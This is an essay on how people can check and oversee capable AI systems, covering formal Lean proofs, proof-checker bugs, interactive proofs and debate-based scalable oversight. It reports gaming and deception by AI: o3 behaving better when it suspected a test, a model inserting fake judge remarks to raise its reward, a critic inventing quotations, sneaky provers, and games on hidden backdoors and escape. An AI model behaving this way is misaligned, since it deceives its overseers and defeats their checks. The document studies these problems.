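Models can also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 2025 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. The model behaved better when the researchers added such remarks to its reasoning and worse when they removed them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests, so the 0.4% can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

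The National Hurricane Center scores hurricane models on their everyday forecasts, so there is no separate test for them to recognise. A chatbot or an official's AI assistant could similarly be scored on a random sample of its real work. That would be good evidence about common mistakes, but even a sample with no errors can miss rare ones, and a model might go wrong only in rare situations where the stakes are high.

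### Outcomes that nobody can score

Forecasts don't change a hurricane's path, but the director's order changed what happened. Once the reservoir is empty and the dam is still standing, a false alarm would look like a success, so the council can't tell whether she prevented a disaster or wasted a harvest unless engineers dig into the dam and find the damage. A parole board that follows a system's advice to keep a man in prison will also never learn whether he would have committed another crime if released. The board could test the advice by releasing some prisoners at random, but few boards would want to explain that decision to a victim.

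Some outcomes come too late to be included in a track record. If a system recommends a site for burying nuclear waste, nobody alive today will see whether the site stays sealed for 10,000 years. People could score the system's predictions of how groundwater will move over the next decade, but they would need an argument from outside that record to show that skill at predicting a decade carries over to predicting 10,000 years.

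People may also disagree about what counts as success. Placani thinks this is a problem for Raz, who requires that people be able to know that an authority helps them act on their reasons. They may be unable to tell whether it does, because what the best reasons recommend is vague, or because they have no common scale for weighing better decisions against the value of deciding for themselves.

Rost warned that even if everyone agreed on the goal, a system far more capable than people could still influence the measures they judged it by. If it ran a country's hospitals, for example, it might improve the figures for survival and waiting times without making anyone healthier. Human managers do this too, as O'Neill complained, but outsiders can catch them because they understand how a waiting list works. Perhaps nobody would understand this system's methods well enough to catch it. Rost concluded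 that even people who care only about results can't be sure of holding such a system to account.

The government could address some of this by fixing the measures in advance, having someone else collect the data, and letting the system run hospitals in only half the districts, chosen at random, to allow a comparison. People also don't need superior intelligence to know what they want measured, since patients can report whether they are in pain. Rost's argument is stronger for slow harms that nobody has thought to measure. Every published figure might improve for ten years while the nurses forgot how to run a ward without the system. No comparison of survival rates would reveal this in time. Someone would have to ask what effects on the staff the system had predicted from its policies, and why it had selected those policies anyway.

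## Can a conclusion be checked without following the argument?

People can sometimes check a conclusion directly, with far less work than it took to reach, instead of relying on a track record from other cases. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do. They don't need to know how someone found the numbers, or to trust that person.

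### A judge who cannot see colours

A judge who can't tell red from green can still test a witness's claim that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. She shows him a ball in each hand, puts both hands behind her back and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows the balls again and asks whether she swapped them. The witness can see the answer if the colours differ, but otherwise he can only guess, and he will be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If he gets all 20 right, the judge can be nearly certain that the colours differ, though she still doesn't know which ball is red.

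In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff turned this kind of exchange into a general theory of interactive proofs. A verifier with limited computing time and the ability to toss coins questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and any prover must have at most a tiny probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. The second requirement matters for AI because it assumes nothing about the prover's motives or the limits of its abilities.

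The ball test also works on a real mathematical problem. Suppose the prover claims that two diagrams of dots joined by lines can't be made identical by relabelling the dots. Nobody knows a short way to prove such claims on paper in every case. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the diagrams, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one she started from. If the diagrams differ only in their labels, the prover has to guess.

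Adi Shamir showed in 1990, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, that a verifier can check any claim a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would take longer than the age of the universe. She does this by questioning a prover she need not trust. Suppose the prover states the total of some formula over every way of setting 100 switches to 0 or 1, which is too many cases to add up. The verifier asks him how the total depends on the first switch alone, and he replies with a short formula. She checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to his total. Then she puts a random number in place of the first switch and makes him defend the result as a new claim about the other 99. If his total was false, any short formula that passes her check must be false too. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so his new claim is almost certainly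 false as well. After 100 rounds no switches remain, and the verifier can check his last claim by doing the calculation herself.

The guarantee depends on the verifier running the test properly. If the witness can see her hands in a mirror, or one ball has a scratch, he can pass whatever the colours are. The claim must also be exact enough that checking it ends in a calculation with a right answer. The theory shows only that some sufficiently powerful prover could establish a true claim, so a real AI system might reach a true conclusion and still be unable to pass the test.

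If the judge had to account to others, a video of the 20 rounds would not convince them, because she and the witness could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A forum would have to take her word that she had tossed a coin. Researchers have extended interactive proofs to debates between AI systems, but a forum can more easily use a formal proof, which anyone with a big enough computer can check again.

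### Four questions about a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now write longer formal proofs in days. In Lean, a program called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects any step that the rules don't allow, whether or not anybody understands the argument.

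The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, advises people to ask four questions before they believe that Lean has confirmed a theorem:

1. Does the statement in Lean say what people mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Do independent checkers accept the proof?

Eight days later Alpöge released his 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities organised their certificate around these questions.

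Only a person can check whether a formal statement says what was meant. The blog post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the two lines as a meaningful statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge used a definition that was already in mathlib. It says that if the zeta function is zero at some number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what happens when each exception is removed. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because the function is zero at all of them. The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function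 in Lean must have a value everywhere. mathlib's version has an arbitrary value of about −0.977 there. An early version of the statement left this exception out, until Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that early version would have been trivially false. Because the value isn't 0, the statement means the same with or without the exception.

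The release also proves four other theorems, which it states in its own wording. Three of them are about functions related to the zeta function. Someone who wants to rely on all five has to read about twenty lines and trust the library's definitions of the terms in them.

Compiling the code, which means having Lean build the complete proof from the files, mainly requires a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where he checked the proof. Dozens of people reported compiling the code for the Riemann proof, all with the same result.

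The third question is needed because a theorem's name may not match what the code proves. Volunteers put the mathlib statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code. They then ran two independent tools to compare that statement with what his code proved, and both found an exact match.

To answer the fourth, people exported the proof as a plain data file, so that no hidden code in the release could interfere, and ran several checkers on it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one checker, nanoda, accepted the whole file in 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. He still had to use some judgement. Older versions of two checkers stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they couldn't handle one kind of definition in it. A third checker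 ran out of steps on 5 of the 175,187 files, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. He reported all of this, so a sceptic can judge whether his explanations are good enough.

Claude had worked out most of the proof and was also involved in checking it. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude had written con-leche. If those had been the only checks, a forum would have had little evidence outside the control of the system whose work it was judging. But Chris Bailey had written nanoda as a separate program, and other people contributed checkers in different programming languages. Anyone who doubts the result can also download the file and run it again, which requires about 100 gigabytes of memory but no knowledge of number theory.

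### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof can pass every mechanical check and still not establish what people say it does. OpenAI's October release included 290 results with Lean code, and the Xena Project counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and the Xena Project's impression is that some of the translations into Lean were unfinished. But a journalist or an official who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had confirmed the main theorem.

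People with no product to sell also overstate what their proofs show. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages had gone beyond what the files proved.

In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction instead of requiring an exact sum, so 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. An ordinary calculation with the number 20 exposed the trick.

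The Goldbach statement is short enough for a careful reader to catch this, but others are not. One Lean project needs more than 10,000 lines on top of mathlib to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. The AI company Axiom's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project post says that nobody has yet claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list.

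According to the post, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that the system proved it. This makes some sense, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to include groups that don't belong would make the theorem weaker but still provable, so a reader still has to rule that out.

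Even if the statement is right, the explanation people read may not be the argument the computer checked. In September OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It released a Lean proof and a 166-page paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the two arguments differ. Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, describes one example, in which controlling a certain quantity takes *m* + 4 derivatives of the force according to the paper and *m* + 5 according to the Lean code. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked the argument in the code, but someone who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true is reading steps that no computer has confirmed. A forum that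 wants both certainty and an explanation therefore can't assume that the computer's check covers the explanation.

### Faults in the checker

On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The proof checkers Lean and nanoda both accepted the disproof, even though it was wrong.

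Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof got through because the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the disproof contained a nonsensical expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but a separate fault made it accept this particular expression. Nanoda's developers had fixed the fault about a week earlier, but Kumar had used the older version. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had read the report of nanoda's fault. On 28 July another researcher reduced the disproof to a few lines that proved a plain contradiction, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

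A researcher at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in security and found several more faults. The release notes for the August version of Lean (2026) list at least five repairs to faults that could have let false proofs through. Malicious code could exploit some of them only while it ran alongside the kernel. Two could also have let a false proof pass when someone exported it and checked it again with the official kernel, though an up-to-date outside checker would have helped.

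Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Lawrence Paulson, who created Lean's rival Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), just after the Collatz episode, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares using a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start either. He would rather keep the kernel so small that little in it can go wrong. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further faults that the OpenAI search had found. This partly answers Paulson, although those faults came from a deliberate search and were not mistakes in a proof that someone believed.

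Lean's developers also tried to prove that a checker cannot be wrong. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, but not mistakes in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same method. The same fault is unlikely to affect both versions.

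This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. For this to matter, a fault in the kernel would also have to have spoiled that proof, which is possible but would take bad luck or a very elaborate plot. Breitner (2026, *Riemann con leche*) has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's faults without being asked.

A false proof can come from outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company Trail of Bits used Lean to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The company used a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. When the piece was set to start at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program gave the whole text. By combining the two answers, the company could prove that an empty text is not empty, and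 anything follows from a contradiction. However, the proof relied on permission to trust the compiled program, and Lean records such permissions as extra axioms. Anyone who asked for the list of axioms would have seen one that didn't belong there.

These episodes suggest that the kernel is no longer the weakest point. People found its faults mostly by looking for them, and they fixed the Collatz one quickly. More often, a file proves something different from what its authors claim, and no new checker will fix that. A forum that can't read Lean should therefore first ask who read the statement and whether that person will vouch for it by name.

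### Programs that come with proofs

Programmers can also state what a program should do and prove that the program does it. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved that if you compress any data under about a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original back. Users can benefit from this proof without following it or the code.

A blogger then tried to break the program and described the attempt in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). He gave Claude a copy without the theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't assume there was nothing to find. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on distorted input and found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered, which is remarkable for software of this kind.

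It did find two faults elsewhere. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash, because nobody had proved anything about the part that reads the stated size. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses and every such proof assumes is correct. So the theorem was true, but a company that advertised the whole program as "proved correct" would have misled its customers. If the crash had lost a hospital's records, the hospital could reasonably have asked why nobody had specified how the program should handle a damaged file.

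### A program that a trusted system cannot vouch for

Proving things about programs is laborious, and a trusted AI system cannot take over the work in every case. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has at least some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

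The proof adapts an argument of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. In the simplest version, A is a system that always gives an answer, and G is a program that runs A on the question of whether G will ever stop. G then runs forever if A outputs "yes" and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

If A output yes, G would run forever and the answer would be false. So if A is accurate, it never outputs yes, and therefore G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in these few steps that G stops, but A itself can never give that answer. Training A to recognise G doesn't help, because the result is a new system, and somebody can write a new G for it.

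Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that answer at random, may never answer, or give rough probabilities instead of definite answers. They also extend it to the question of whether a program will ever do something on a list of harmful actions, which sounds alarming for anyone who hopes to use AI to check other AI for safety.

But the theorem implies less about actual systems than its title may suggest. By this definition, a system falls short of human-level reasoning if it fails on a single problem, and the problem in the proof is a program written to contradict that system. The system could check every program that anybody ever wanted to run and still fail. People have the same limitation. Consider the sentence "The director of the water authority will never truthfully assert this sentence." She can't truthfully assert it, so it is true, and everyone except her can say so.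 This doesn't show that she reasons worse than other people, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that humans are superior in general.

The definitions also leave out most of what accountability is about. Under them, a system is accurate if its answers are right, whether or not it can support them, and people trust it if they assume it is accurate, even for bad reasons. If the system has to supply a proof that a separate checker accepts, people no longer need to make that assumption. They have to trust the checker instead, and Gödel's work sets a limit there that is harder to avoid, because he showed that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This is why the proof about con-leche has to assume that set theory is consistent. Mathematicians have relied on that assumption for about a century, and it is much safer than assuming that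 a company's product is accurate.

### Sentences and policies

Panigrahy and Sharan also mention that it can be hard even to define "safe" for a complex task. Most decisions that people want officials to answer for have the same problem. A computer can check that a prison sentence is within the range the law allows and that the court subtracted the time already served. To check that the sentence is fair, the computer would need a definition of fairness, and people have several that conflict.

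Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, and it performs as follows in two groups of 100 people. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who go on to reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Flagged people who would not have reoffended | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

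The vendor can prove that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, while a defendant in group A can prove that a harmless person in that group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other. People had much the same argument about the tool in the *Loomis* case. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can have equally reliable flags in both and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. A proof checker such as Lean could confirm either side's arithmetic, but a court would still have to decide which kind of fairness it owes defendants.

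Policies are even harder to check. The colour-blind judge could mark the witness's answers because she knew whether she had swapped the balls, and Shamir's verifier could do the last calculation herself. But nobody knows for certain whether it is wise to raise a tax, or how much of a harvest is worth giving up for a smaller risk of flooding, so there is no known answer to check a recommendation against.

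Officials could still write more of their rules in a form that a computer can check. A council might decide in advance how high the risk to the town must be before the water authority may empty the reservoir. A computer could then confirm that an order followed the rule, given the system's estimate of the risk, and the farmers could argue with the council about the rule without knowing anything about dams. Arkansas could have asked for a proof that its software did what the state's written criteria for home care required. If those criteria had covered cerebral palsy properly, trying to prove this would probably have exposed the mistake before anyone lost hours of care. But even software that followed the criteria perfectly might have given too little help to someone who couldn't get out of bed alone. To show that, she would have had to describe her day to somebody with the power to change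 the criteria.

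## Can a weaker judge decide well when AI systems argue or criticise?

A proof checker can't settle whether protecting the town was worth a harvest, and the councillors don't know enough about dams to work out alone whether a half-empty reservoir would have been enough. But a second AI system might know enough to challenge the first one's case. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for such methods, in which weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, usually with AI's help. Brewer would expect the councillors to do no better than chance if the two systems were evenly matched. Supporters hope that good rules for the argument can improve those odds.

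### Ten steps to a single number

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time, and prefers it again when the other replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until neither system can add anything that would change her mind.

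The debaters follow one line of argument down to a point that the judge can settle, instead of listing every consideration, and in some cases that is provably enough. Suppose a system claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000. The true number is 168, but the judge doesn't know this and doesn't want to count. She makes the system split its total, and it says there are 95 primes up to 500 and 74 above. The challenger, which can count the primes, objects to the 74. The system splits that into 37 primes between 501 and 750 and 37 between 751 and 1,000, and the challenger objects to the second 37. After at most ten splits they are arguing about a single number, say 763, which the system has counted as prime. The challenger points out that it is 7 × 109. The judge now knows that the total of 169 is wrong, after adding a few pairs of numbers and doing one multiplication. For the primes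 up to a billion, she would need about 30 splits.

Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides of a debate argue as well as possible, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory. Interactive proofs reach the same class of questions, but the judge has to do the questioning herself. In a debate of two statements, a claim stands if its defender can say something that no reply can defeat. Each further exchange adds another layer of replies, which lets the judge settle questions far beyond those she could settle by checking a single piece of evidence.

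The theorem assumes ideal debaters and a judge who never gets the last step wrong. With real people and AI, the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show where this is true. The judge must also see the evidence, because two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows her the coin. And the debaters must really compete, since two systems that cooperated could agree on a falsehood.

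"AI Safety via Debate" reported a small first experiment in which the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels to support rival answers.

### Judges who had not read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater argued for one of them over three rounds. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

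| Judges | With no help | After questioning one AI adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers assigned the adviser in the middle column an answer to argue for, and half the time it was the wrong one. Judges got worse when the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, but they got better when the debaters became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. This is good evidence for the central claim, at least where one side can quote a passage that proves its point.

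But any of these judges could have answered most of the questions by reading the story. The debaters had more information than the judges but were no more capable, and debate helped partly by finding the relevant passage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore added tasks such as mathematics and logic, in which weaker AI models judged stronger ones and could see everything the debaters saw. Across all nine tasks, debate beat a single adviser with an assigned answer. But debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone, unless the researchers had hidden a text from the judge.

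The researchers also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to what happens when an official consults a chatbot. A single adviser was as convincing when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued against it, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and only slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Judges who know less than the debaters

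The council's problem is that the system is better than the councillors at judging dams, and letting them read its files wouldn't change that. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation. The researchers had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-experts, and gave the debaters no secret documents. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. In the group that read debates, 41.3% chose the correct statement from a pair beforehand and 57.6% did so afterwards. People who questioned a single AI adviser did not improve.

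So debate corrected some mistakes, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Of the judges who were at least 75% sure of their verdict, 74% were right. Combining several people's verdicts also helped, and groups that gave more weight to confident members' votes went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with one another made no further difference. A council might therefore do better to vote soon after hearing the arguments than to talk until everyone agrees.

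Replacing the people with weaker AI models mostly didn't work. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% as a judge after debates, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Weak judges may do better with a less combative format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreement step by step, and the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate. Stronger judges did slightly worse, perhaps because they could learn something from the debate. A judge who relies on two systems agreeing also has less protection if both are wrong.

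Other experiments with people cast doubt on the central claim. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate detective puzzles with known culprits. In some versions, one side used jargon, padding, fallacies or an early claim meant to stick in the judge's mind, while the evidence stayed the same. Among 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI model, so a typical trick might have a smaller effect. But training an AI system to win debates would also favour the tricks that worked.

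In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to language models that argued for true or false answers. When people were unsure of the answer, the models were equally persuasive either way. Models arguing for false answers were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but this protection is limited because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The conversations had no opponent, so they don't show that lies win debates, but they do suggest that an unsure judge would depend almost entirely on the opponent to expose a false argument.

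### Critics instead of opponents

A judge may not need a full debate. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to point out problems in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. But the models also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer false ones.

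A critic does not always help a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker AI judges on a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, with no information hidden from the judges. Three of the five pairs of models did clearly better with a critic than when the stronger model only defended its own answer. Their judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and were no more likely to reject right ones. The other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, gained nothing. The judges also did less checking of their own after a critic had given its opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony to summarise.

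Elasky and colleagues suggest testing beforehand whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. Five critic-judge pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a water authority could easily run the same test on old cases. It could also save money by stopping after one critique, which gave nearly all the benefit, since further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

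How well a judge decides also depends on what the AI shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. So a critic might help the council more by pointing to the gauge readings than by saying that the order was a mistake.

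### Training systems that judges can check

Developers could also use a judge's verdicts to train models, rewarding answers that withstand criticism. If they reward a model only for getting the right answer, its written solutions can become harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" version of a larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" version for wrong solutions that it accepted. Then they retrained the verifier on solutions from both versions and repeated the process.

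As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions, even though the researchers had trained it to satisfy a small model rather than people. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky model's solutions. The same process that makes honest work easier to check can therefore also produce a model skilled at producing work that only looks right, and developers would have to be sure which model they were releasing.

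In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the model trained without an opponent, it soon learned to please the judge instead. It began writing remarks that posed as the judge's own, and by 60% of the way through training nearly every solution contained them. The judge's marks kept rising while the answers got worse.

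The researchers then trained the model as a critic too, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. More importantly, the share stayed near its peak as training continued. This is valuable because developers couldn't tell when to stop training if nobody knew the right answers.

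The critic did not always argue fairly, though. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words or fewer. They told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because attacks were rewarded. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Adding a round of rebuttal repaired some of the damage. All of this happened in mathematics, where a false quotation is easy to expose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

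### When the gap widens

These methods seem to get weaker when the AI is far ahead of its judge, which is when people need them most. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. They measured strength with Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer has rating *G* and the other side *H*, the overseer's expected chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)). An overseer with the same rating as its opponent can expect to win half its games, and one rated 400 points lower can expect to win one in eleven.

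A model's general rating, based on public votes on which of two models answered better, may not match its skill at a particular game. So the researchers measured how quickly each side improved at each game as general ability rose, and used this to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general rating.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
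| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate looks by far the best, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate gives almost no help. The estimates also assume that people take smaller steps when these would work better than crossing the whole gap at once. A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. However, every step has to succeed, and three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time.

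More encouragingly, stronger models in the main debate test were better judges but no more persuasive as debaters, so a system built specially for judging might keep up for a while. The exact percentages are a poor guide to today's systems, because the researchers told the models to be deceptive but did not train them for it, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. The decline as the gap grows is better supported, because it appeared in all four games.

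### A mistake that nobody can find

In the debate about prime numbers, the challenger always knew which half contained the lie. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater in debates between people can often prevent this by building an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

An AI system could claim that a number several hundred digits long is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Quick tests like Miller's show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. To defend it, the system divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of those statements is false, but to know which, the challenger would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that for such a number in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A challenger that guesses will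 probably attack a true statement and lose. The judge could run the quick test herself in this case, but on most questions she has no such test, and the challenger can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest challenger could also say about a sound argument.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge, which removes much of debate's appeal.

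In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) replace the challenger with an estimator, which doesn't have to find the mistake and only estimates how likely each of the prover's claims is to be true. The prover then picks a claim, states whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and defends that claim in the next round. The prover scores points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if the prover has the direction right. A human judges the final claim.

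Suppose that one of the prover's ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true but also states that exactly one is false, which means that the argument as a whole fails. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides another mistake in the same way inside that claim, the estimate in the next round will be off by about one point. The prover gains almost nothing from a mistake that it can't find either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can limit the prover's gain in this way, on average, without using much more computation than the prover.

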